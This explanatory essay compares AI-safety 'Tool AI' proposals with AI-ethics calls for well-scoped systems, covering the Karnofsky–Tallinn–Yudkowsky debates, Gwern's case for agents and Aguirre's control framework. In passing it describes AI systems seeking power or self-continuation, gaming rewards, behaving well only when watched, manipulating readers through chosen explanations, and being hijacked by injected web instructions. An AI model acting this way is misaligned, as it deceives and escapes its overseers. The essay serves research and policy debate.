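# Tool AI in safety proposals and well-scoped systems in AI-ethics proposals

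## The two proposals and the words they share

Tool AI and well-scoped systems are two proposals for what developers should build instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. Tool AI comes from AI safety, a field concerned mainly that people may lose control of very capable systems. The call for well-scoped systems comes from AI ethics, where researchers mainly study the harm that AI products and the companies behind them do to people now. The two groups often disagree, sometimes bitterly, but both advise developers in nearly the same words to stop trying to build AGI and build tools. Either they are recommending the same policy for different reasons, or they are using similar words for different machines.

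### Narrow AI, general AI and agents

Narrow AI is AI that developers train for one task or a small family of tasks, such as filtering spam. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. For example, a chatbot such as ChatGPT can draft a letter to a landlord and then explain a clause in the lease. Many systems fall between these two categories.

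Autonomy is a separate property, the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person's input or approval. A robot vacuum cleaner has a fair amount of autonomy because it picks its own route around the furniture, even though it does only one job. A chatbot that only answers questions can discuss almost anything but can't act on what it discusses.

An agent is a system that acts towards a goal instead of only reporting results to a person. A travel program that lists the morning trains and leaves the booking to its user is a passive system, while one that buys the ticket and moves the clashing appointment is an agent. Both programs can use the same language model, but the software around the model shows its output to a person in the first and carries it out in the second.

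AGI is harder to illustrate, because there is no example that everyone accepts. The nearest everyday comparison is an office colleague who can take on most new assignments and complete them alone. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of a more commercial definition, in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI means systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The paper offers no definition of its own, because the dispute over the term is part of its subject.

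### The safety authors

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligent machines. He objected that the institute seemed to neglect this distinction, and the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his objection. A tool in his sense works out the best action and explains it to a user, who then decides what to do. Another post, *Tools versus agents*, quotes the full definition.

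Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, turned the idea into a political programme. The executive summary of his *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines Tool AI as systems that may be strong in autonomy, generality or intelligence but do not combine high levels of all three. He wants governments to enforce this limit, partly by capping the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the case for the campaign's page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*. He wrote that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it for the enormous benefits they expect, and that those benefits are available without it.

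*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals in the world. The first use the paper lists for it is as a tool for human scientists.

### The ethics authors

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Google fired her in December 2020 after she refused to withdraw an unpublished article on the dangers of large language models, according to The Stanford Daily's *'Utopia for Whom?'* (2023). She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021. According to TIME, DAIR studies both the AI industry's dependence on poorly paid and precarious workers, many of them in the Global South, and the ideas that motivate people to try to build AGI.

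In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), a paper from the second track, Gebru and Émile Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, because engineers can test a system only against a stated purpose. Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement and now criticises it.

TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping schools of thought with followers in the technology industry. They argue that these schools descend from Anglo-American eugenics and provide much of the motive for building AGI.

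Blili-Hamelin and his fifteen co-authors work at universities, nonprofits and companies, including Google and Hugging Face. They take a milder position, asking researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal and to pursue many specific goals, chosen with the people the technology will affect. They do not ask for a ban, and they concede that someone might find a way to pursue AGI that avoids the faults they describe. They also cite Gebru and Torres on the difficulty of testing a system that its makers advertise as suitable for every environment.

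Much of the hostility between the camps comes from the TESCREAL thesis, which counts effective altruism and rationalism among the forces behind the race to AGI. Worry about AI catastrophe is common in both movements. The page for DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* alleges that people in the TESCREAL movement use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that Torres treats loosely connected beliefs as a single ideology. Brennan sees the real dispute as factual, since anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than someone who does not.

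The charge of evasion applies less to Aguirre and Bengio than to a company that builds AGI and calls the work safety, since both men are asking companies to stop doing that. It still partly applies to them, because neither permanently rules out more powerful systems.

### What each side fears

The main fear in the safety proposals is that people will lose control of AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to specify a goal so completely that a capable agent cannot satisfy its letter and defeat its purpose. Training can also leave a system with a goal that produces the right behaviour in tests and the wrong behaviour in use. And almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep itself running and gain power, since it can achieve little once it is switched off. If such an agent is better than its operators at planning and persuasion, they may never regain control, and the worst outcome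 is human extinction. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how likely this is, but argue that precaution is warranted because the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. Aguirre also warns of weapons of mass destruction spreading to more hands, war between states that fear falling behind, and an economy in which a few giant companies have replaced most human workers with AI.

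The ethics proposals respond to what companies are already doing in AGI's name. Gebru told her Stanford audience that the things to fight were "unsafe products, worker exploitation and centralization of power". On this view, a product is unsafe when nobody has said what it is for, because nobody can then test whether it does that job. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds that the datasets behind these models are so large that their builders are less likely to document or understand them. The harm from unsafe outputs, like the environmental damage from training, falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. Gebru cited image generators, which people had used for harassment campaigns and deepfakes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to recognition software from Google, Apple and Meta that mistook Black people for gorillas,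 a fault that they say persisted more than eight years after its discovery. Labelling photographs is a fairly narrow task, which helps to explain why the ethics proposals require more than narrowness.

Aguirre and Gebru both fear the concentration of power in a handful of companies, which Aguirre lists first among his threats. Aguirre also worries that AI will replace workers, while Gebru worries that companies underpay the workers who produce it. The ethics authors can point to people who have already suffered harm, whereas the worst cases in Aguirre and Bengio are projections based on argument and early signs. For example, by early 2025 a leading developer had observed one model attempting to tamper with its own reward. Those attempts failed, and the model was far weaker than the systems Bengio has in mind. This difference in evidence does not settle which danger is greater, because the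 safety authors argue that it would be too late to act once the harm had happened.

### Similar words

Gebru used her phrase first, saying in the 2023 talk that AI should consist of "well-scoped, well-defined systems". A year later, Gebru and Torres similarly recommended "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". Aguirre, in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, calls Tool AI "a controllable tool for human use". In plainer terms, he told the podcast network TWiT that the AI systems of the day mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". The phrases are all modest in tone and suggest a dislike of grand projects, but Gebru's adjectives describe the system's task, whereas Aguirre's describe who is in charge of it.

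The same vocabulary has since spread to public campaigns. In October 2025 a group that included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The text they signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, opens with a paragraph of context, which begins with the hope that "innovative AI tools" may bring health and prosperity. The demand itself, which contains neither "tools" nor "AGI", is for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

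In the institute's press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (the version dated March 2026 on the institute's website), Hardin (2026) goes further, writing that leading figures want "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in fields such as health and energy. "Controllable" is Aguirre's requirement, while "specific problems" is much closer to Gebru's. Aguirre's own essay does not insist on specific problems, since he would allow general passive "oracles", systems that answer questions on any subject and take no action. The institute's publications therefore differ on which systems count as tools.

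*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, uses the phrase "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" in its preamble. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the declaration's endorsers, who include Bengio, Russell, Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, a prominent critic of the power of large technology companies. A phrase that all of them can support reflects something of the mood of 2026, but it does little to specify which machines a developer may build.

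The proposals also differ in what they mean by "AGI", which both want to avoid. Aguirre's definition requires AGI to be highly autonomous. Gebru and Torres, in an abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describe it as "an imagined system with more intelligence than anything we have ever seen", which doesn't mention autonomy. A system that could answer any question but never act would not be AGI by Aguirre's definition but could be by theirs.

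The two sides also mean different things by "instead". Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI will help researchers reach superintelligence with less danger. Gebru called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and gave no date or condition after which it would become acceptable.

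Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the word "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people who share a term wrongly conclude that they share a goal. The same could be true of "tool". To find out, we can turn each proposal into a test, apply both tests to the same systems, and see whether they admit the same systems, forbid the same systems, or neither. The safety test is mainly about how far a system acts on its own, and a general system may pass it. To pass the ethics test, a system needs a defined task, known users and curated data, meaning data that someone chose and documented for a purpose. A test can also have outcomes between permitted and forbidden. Aguirre, for example, leaves room for systems that he would permit only with major efforts to manage them, so the two tests could forbid the same systems and still differ on which ones a developer may build freely.

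## Tool AI as advice without action

In Karnofsky's 2012 distinction, tools and agents both calculate, from the data they have, which action would do best on some measure. They differ only in the next step, where the agent carries out the action and the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the other high-scoring options.

Karnofsky's usual example was Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes how the program compares several routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one in a form a driver can follow. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Suppose the program predicts 35 minutes by the motorway and 42 by the coast road. It displays the motorway route and does nothing more. A self-driving car could make the same prediction from the same data, but it would then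 drive down the motorway.

### One line of code

Karnofsky had put the idea into code a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the Singularity Institute's work was urgent. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published the call that began it and the six weeks of emails that followed. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the institute's concepts would apply to whatever eventually happened. In the emails Karnofsky sketched what he called a "Google Maps AGI". A simplified version looks like this:

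```
goal = understand(request)
best = none
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if goal(outcome) is the highest score so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. The loop then predicts the outcome of each possible action and keeps the action whose outcome scores highest. In symbols, the program finds the action a that maximises U(f(a, D)), where D is the data, f predicts an outcome and U scores it. The last line explains the chosen action to the user. Changing only `report` to `execute` turns the program into an agent.

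Karnofsky's argument that tools are safe depends on that last line. The program searches for a maximum but does nothing to bring it about. Its display routine is fixed in advance and shows whatever ranked highest, so the program does not choose its words for their effect on the user. It may misinterpret a request and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, and he thought it a mistake to say that such a program wants anything.

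Even in Karnofsky's own account, reporting and acting are not perfectly separate. A program that lacks data may have to collect it, which is already a kind of action. His answer was to treat the data as fixed, or to allow a few harmless ways of collecting more, such as queries to a Google service. The program would propose any other way of collecting data to a person. As people learned which of these proposals they could safely stop reviewing, they could give the program more freedom. By this standard, a chatbot that looks something up before answering is still a tool.

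The code does not limit what the user may request. Karnofsky thought a tool could be an AGI, and he expected AGI to take this form by default. Late in the exchange, Tallinn defined AGI as a system that does every intellectual task better than the best human teams. Karnofsky still saw nothing in the code that would make such a system do more than think and report. He expected it to be capable of designing superweapons and curing every disease, and he called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He claimed it was safe only in the sense that it would not act on its own. Gebru's requirement that a system have a defined task would exclude it.

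### Tools and oracles

Safety researchers already called a machine that only answers questions an oracle. In 2011 Karnofsky was willing to call his Google Maps AGI a form of oracle, but by 2012 he thought the word was misleading because it suggested a machine with one of two kinds of goals, and his tool had neither. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was usually an agent with its own goals that people had confined and hoped to control. On another reading, it was a machine with the goal of answering helpfully, which he thought might be as hard to specify as the goals of a safe agent.

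The distinction matters because a standing goal can extend beyond the current question. An oracle built to give accurate answers could improve its accuracy by steering its users towards easy questions or by making the world easier to predict. A route planner cannot gain in this way, because its score for one journey does not affect the next. The main dispute became whether a superhuman planner could be as simple as a route planner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, thought it could not, and he continued to call Karnofsky's tool a planning oracle.

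### Tallinn's master program

Tallinn's main objection was that the last line is too easy to change. Someone could write what he called a trivial "master" program, which repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and performs it. In his example, the master program keeps requesting the best data packets to send over the internet in order to strip the atmosphere of oxygen. The tool only reports, as Karnofsky specified, but the two programs together are an agent.

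Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably produce a powerful agent, although he thought one that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body. But he disagreed about what people would do. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, and that no reasonable person is tempted to. He expected people to give software the means to act only when they were very confident that it was safe.

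Tallinn then argued that if several groups owned such tools, competition would push each group to cut the time its machine spent waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky agreed but thought this pressure hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner could probably take over the world using the tool's advice alone. In 2012 he added that a programmer who released an agent to win a race would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of how to make the agent safe. He proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

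Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about software that improves itself. Tallinn expected developers to ask the tool for better versions of its own code, since every software team is short of good programmers. Karnofsky replied that the developers could read its suggestions and decide whether to use them, as a driver does with a suggested route. In his 2012 critique, he went a little further and allowed a program to improve itself for a set number of rounds, then stop and produce a new tool.

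Tallinn worried most about the prediction function, which he called "a rug" that hid every unsolved problem. A machine trying to answer a very hard mathematical question could benefit from more computing power, and he asked what would stop it from taking some. Karnofsky saw the function as only a formula that turns data into predictions. He thought a computer could estimate the results of an action without performing it, as people can.

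By the end, Tallinn had summarized Karnofsky's position as three claims: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Because all three had to be true, Tallinn put their joint probability below 10%, and probably below 1% after weighing the other evidence. Karnofsky did not fully accept the summary. He thought their remaining differences came from philosophy and from intuitions about how people would use AI. There are now fifteen years of events against which to check those intuitions.

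### Yudkowsky on searching and explaining

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that Karnofsky's code hid hard problems behind simple English. No program can check every possible action, and even Google Maps does not check every route. A program needs shortcuts for choosing which options to examine, so its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's goal. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers took about thirty years to produce a program that could solve any position in at most twenty moves. A machine that outplanned people in every field would have to invent methods like that for itself, and it would have little in common with a program that simply works through a list of options.

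Yudkowsky thought that the `report` line was just as hard. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may have no way to check the claim. If the machine is made to give higher scores to plans that people understand, it will select explanations for their effect on the reader, which Karnofsky had hoped a fixed display would prevent. In an example he adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain. The patient gives up and dies, which the machine counts as getting rid of the disease at no cost.

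Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents*. A real plan might consist of thousands of computer commands, payments and emails, so people would have to judge it almost entirely by the machine's summary. They could not train the machine by choosing the best of several summaries, because they would not know what the plans did. Armstrong thought a tool had one advantage, because the humans carrying out its plan would soon notice and stop if it began with killing people one by one. But a tool that took this into account would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Some commenters objected that he was assuming a machine with hidden reasoning, when Karnofsky had proposed one whose reasoning its users could inspect.

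Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky in the comments with a procedure for using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent. If someone could build a usable approximation of AIXI, the program would compute a plan, print it and answer questions about its effects, but it would contain no code for carrying the plan out. People would study the output, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and then carry them out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many reliable rounds. Developers would learn by experiment, whereas the institute hoped to work out in theory how to make an AI safe before anyone ran it.

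Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not represent what Karnofsky wanted, because it can only pursue goals about its own sensory input and its internal models need not make sense to a person. He added that asking a machine about a plan's effects would help only if it knew which effects people care about. For example, a plan to free up storage on the world's computers might wipe everyone's music collection, and the machine might leave this out of its list of effects. Karnofsky countered that developers face such problems constantly and solve them with good interfaces. Google Maps does not reason the way a driver does, but its map shows the driver what the route involves. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its individual predictions are much harder to explain.

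He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all existing software could run as a tool. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, stability control corrects a car without first advising the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People remember the software that advises them because it is the software they see.

### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen addressed the question of what people would choose to build. Branwen claimed that agents are worth more money than tools, and that being free to choose its own computations makes a system more intelligent.

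The economic claim rests partly on Amdahl's law. Under this law, if one step takes up a fraction p of a process's time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. This speedup never exceeds 1 / (1 − p), however large s is. Gwern applied the law to a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay. Even an infinitely fast program could then only double the speed of trading. As software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining time, so the gain from removing the person grows.

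Gwern's most detailed example is advanced chess, where a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern says that from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks in the wrong place, decided more and more games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But the winner of a chess game is undisputed, whereas in most work somebody also has to decide what counts as a good result, and it may be worth keeping a person for that even if they are slow.

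Gwern also doubted that keeping a person in the process guarantees safety. People check a machine less as they come to trust it, and this also happens with risk scores that only advise. Customers also usually want a result, and advice is a substitute for it, as when someone asks for directions in order to get somewhere. He allowed that regulation or the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the move to agents, but he thought there would always be pressure to make it.

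The claim about intelligence is that a learning system does better if it can look again at the difficult part of a picture, spend longer on a hard problem, or request the example that would teach it most. For example, finding a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within one degree would take on the order of a hundred tests at random temperatures. It takes seven if each test is at the midpoint of the remaining range. Gwern cites a general result of this form for a simple problem, where choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

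AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows how much a system can gain from practice. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself and became better than any human. Gwern also argues that an agent can always at least match a tool because it can decline to act when acting does not help, though he notes that it needs enough data to learn when to hold back. This argument compares only performance and does not address the harm an agent can do when it acts wrongly.

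Much of this evidence is compatible with Karnofsky's definition, which draws the line between tool and agent where an output takes effect in the world. A network that chooses where to look in a picture affects only its own calculations. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and the finished program could display its preferred move and leave the rest to a human player. Gwern's argument does challenge the definition when a system can only learn by acting in the world, as with a robot that must practise gripping objects. On the economics, Gwern's reading list includes a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win anyway.

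### From chat models to agents

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, looked much like the system Karnofsky had forecast. It could discuss almost any subject but took no actions. In 2012 Yudkowsky had called getting an AI to understand human language a very hard problem. Chat models went a long way towards solving it while taking almost no actions. They usually understand what the user meant by a request, which is what the first line of Karnofsky's code is meant to do.

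Karnofsky had expected separate steps for listing, predicting and scoring, with visible results, but a language model produces its answer a piece at a time from billions of learned numbers. Its users cannot see which alternatives it passed over or why, and any explanation it gives is more text from the same process. Developers also tuned these models on people's ratings of their answers, which is close to the kind of criterion Armstrong had warned against for summaries. Armstrong and Yudkowsky were nearer the truth than Karnofsky about the difficulty of the `report` line.

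Tallinn's master program appeared within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. AutoGPT, a free program, prompted the model for the next step towards a goal, carried it out, returned the result and prompted it again. Building this loop was as easy as Tallinn had said it would be, but the resulting agent performed poorly and often repeated steps without making progress. Karnofsky's view that the loop would "probably though not definitely" yield a powerful agent holds up fairly well for that year.

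METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how weak these early agents were and how later ones performed. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at three and a half minutes.

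Developers then began using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released one such model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in a demanding American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Its results also improved when it had longer to think. This is good evidence for Gwern's claim about systems choosing their own computations. But o1 made those choices within its own reasoning and then reported an answer, so a system can become much more intelligent this way and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

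From 2025, developers trained and sold agents. In January OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and order goods for its user. A month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. METR's January 2026 table gives the first four time horizons below. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

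| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The exact values are uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its figures for recent models downward by up to 20%, so the January numbers for 2025 models are probably somewhat high. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not consider its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Even so, the horizons would still be hours rather than minutes. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the figure does not mean that the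 agent can work unattended for 12 hours. The tests also measure what a model can do alone, which may be more than its customers allow.

Gwern was right about the direction of the market. Companies trained general models to act and sold them as agents, although chat models that only answered were already popular. But companies release what they expect to sell, so their releases do not show that agents earn more than tools. People also remained part of the process. Operator asked its user to confirm before it placed an order, and Claude Code by default asked permission before it changed a file. Each pause slows the work, as Amdahl's law implies, but the developers evidently thought the delay was worth it.

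Karnofsky's prediction about caution fared worst. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the product's safety document, listed the risk that instructions hidden in a web page could hijack the agent. OpenAI added safeguards and released Operator as a preview, a much weaker precaution than waiting until one is very confident. His proposal to stop people from launching unsafe agents has held up better, but such a rule has to cover the software around a model, because the same model can answer questions in a chat window or run in a loop as an agent. Aguirre later proposed rules of this kind based on a wider definition of Tool AI, while Bengio and colleagues proposed changing the model itself, by building a predictor that has no goals of its own.

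## Tool AI defined by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Karnofsky sorted systems by whether they report an answer or act on it. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), sorts them by autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. He expands AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". At the time, he thought that only humans combined high levels of all three, and he wanted to keep it that way. A machine that lacks a high level of one or more of them can be a tool.

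In an appendix, Aguirre defines a high level of each property. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. It also qualifies if someone could easily make it do these things. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

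The provision about easy changes addresses Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky's tool. Aguirre counts an adviser as autonomous if a few lines of code would turn it into a capable agent. Karnofsky's superhuman planner would therefore be forbidden under Aguirre's definition, because although it only gave advice, changing one line would make it an agent.

### The eight combinations

If each property is either high or low, there are eight kinds of system. This is a simplification, because Aguirre thinks the properties vary by degree, but his proposed rules use the same two levels. He gives an example of every combination except the first.

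| Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Example | Aguirre's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | Siri | no requirements |
| high | low | low | a program that bids in auctions | least problematic |
| low | high | low | a small language model | least problematic |
| low | low | high | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | least problematic |
| high | high | low | a trustworthy but limited personal assistant | major effort to manage |
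| high | low | high | a self-driving car | major effort to manage |
| low | high | high | an expert oracle that only answers questions | major effort to manage |
| high | high | high | full AGI | closed |

Aguirre names Siri as a narrow system that falls short of expert performance. Placing Siri in the top row also assumes that it has low autonomy, which seems fair for an assistant that mostly waits for requests. The self-driving car belongs in its row only if it drives about as well as an expert. If it drives worse than that, it belongs in the same row as the auction program.

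MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without being told the rules, is harder to place. Aguirre uses it as an example of strong generality, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and he elsewhere describes narrow AI as AI that needs retraining for a new task. The learning method is general but each trained network is narrow, so a regulator would have to decide which to grade.

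The grade is how many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are high, and the gate closes only at 3. Systems with two high properties have wider uses than systems with one, but are also riskier. Even a proper tool can be dangerous, and Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

His proposed safety rules also depend on how many of the three properties are strong. A developer could train a system with one strong property without permission, though releasing it might require a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its use. With two strong properties, the developer would have to register the system with a national authority. Before release, the authority would also have to approve a safety case showing that the risk of major harm was below a set level, and independent auditors would attack the system to find faults.

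Developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm without anyone having to prove they were at fault. They would face ordinary liability instead if they showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive. The self-driving car would qualify because it is narrow. A system that used little computing power, or came with a strong enough guarantee of control, would also qualify.

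Aguirre's rules would still let a national authority approve the training of a system with all three properties, provided its developer guaranteed a limit on the risk and included, among other things, a kill switch that nobody could remove. His only outright ban covers models above certain limits on computing power, and it would last until countries agreed to lift it. According to the home page of the Keep the Future Human campaign, nobody may build highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems "until we can guarantee they are secure". In practice this condition comes close to a ban, because Aguirre thinks nobody can give such a guarantee with current methods.

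### Two definitions of Tool AI

In his chapter on what to build instead of AGI, Aguirre defines Tool AI as controllable AI outside the "triple intersection", his name for the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Seven of the eight rows can qualify as Tool AI. They include auction programs and self-driving cars, which act without asking anyone and which Karnofsky would have called agents. They also include oracles with expert knowledge of every subject, as long as nobody could easily turn them into agents.

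In a table of AI types earlier in the essay, Aguirre defines Tool AI as a combination of "human-competitive general-purpose AI, narrow AI, and guaranteed control" that supports human decisions. "Human-competitive" means performing at roughly the level of an average person. His examples are advanced coding assistants, research tools and data analysis platforms. He also includes competent agents if they are narrow and controllable.

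The definition by ingredients is much stricter and rules out four systems that can be tools under the definition by exclusion: AlphaFold has no general part, a small language model has no narrow part, a self-driving car makes decisions instead of supporting someone else's, and an expert oracle's general part is too capable. Read literally, the stricter definition might even exclude the coding assistants that Aguirre lists, since probably no assistant on sale in 2025 had guaranteed control in his sense.

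The table probably describes the kind of product that Aguirre wants companies to make, not a condition that every tool must meet. Narrow systems can be superhuman with very little computation. Developers used about a hundred-thousandth as much for AlphaFold as for GPT-4. But narrow systems can fail in unusual cases. Driving is nominally a narrow task, yet a reliable self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world. Aguirre suggests that a developer with a fixed computing budget could spend half on general training and half on a smaller range of tasks. The model would be superhuman within that range and close to human elsewhere, so it would have some common sense for handling unusual cases.

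His proposed laws rely on the definition by exclusion, so that is the one developers would have to meet.

### A number and a reason to believe it

Both definitions require control, which Aguirre divides into two parts. The first is a matter of design: people should be closely involved in what the system does and make the important decisions themselves, though experiments would have to test whether they catch its mistakes. For whatever the system does alone, he demands a guarantee, meaning a probability that some event will happen, together with "a reason to believe that number". Engineers in other safety-critical fields already provide such figures when they publish expected numbers of accidents or the mean time between failures.

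Suppose a company claims that its agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of a million. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day and failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Even a very low failure rate per task can mean frequent breaches in a popular product, so a useful guarantee has to specify how much use it covers.

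It is harder to justify a claimed failure rate than to state one. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To support a claimed rate of one in a million by testing alone, they would need about three million trials without a failure, all resembling real use. Even these trials would not detect an agent that behaved well only while people were watching, because it would pass all of them.

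This makes formal verification attractive. Engineers state a property precisely, such as Aguirre's example that a human can shut the program down, and then prove that the program has it in every possible run. They can already do this for simple properties of short programs. Aguirre expects AI that writes proofs to extend the method to much more complex programs, such as the wrappers around AI models, and perhaps to the models themselves. He calls this very ambitious and thinks it would need quite different kinds of AI, because current systems are unpredictable even in principle.

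If a travel agent program can pay only through a wrapper, a short piece of code that rejects any charge above €500, engineers could probably prove that no single payment will exceed €500, whatever the language model requests. This would not prove that the program books the right train, or that it never splits one large purchase into several small ones. Similarly, a proof that an off switch works does not ensure that anyone will press it in time.

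Aguirre returned to the problem of control in *Control Inversion*, a later essay about superintelligent agents. He writes that meaningful control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not keep these abilities over a superintelligence. He compares its operators to the chief executive of a fast-growing company who experiences one day for every fifty that the staff do. Even if the staff were perfectly loyal, the executive could not follow what they were doing, let alone correct it.

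The grid of eight combinations gives the three properties equal weight, but in *Control Inversion* Aguirre emphasizes autonomy. He writes that AI will increasingly absorb power as it becomes "more intelligent, general, and especially autonomous", whereas a tool gives power to its user. His argument mainly concerns superintelligence, so it is weaker evidence about systems that only just have all three properties. He leaves open a possible route to controlled superintelligence, in which developers formally verify each system and expand its abilities gradually, but he thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice.

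Jack Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 435* that the essay "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies building the agents that worry Aguirre. Aguirre was still contrasting tools with substitutes for people in a May 2026 podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

### General systems made of bounded parts

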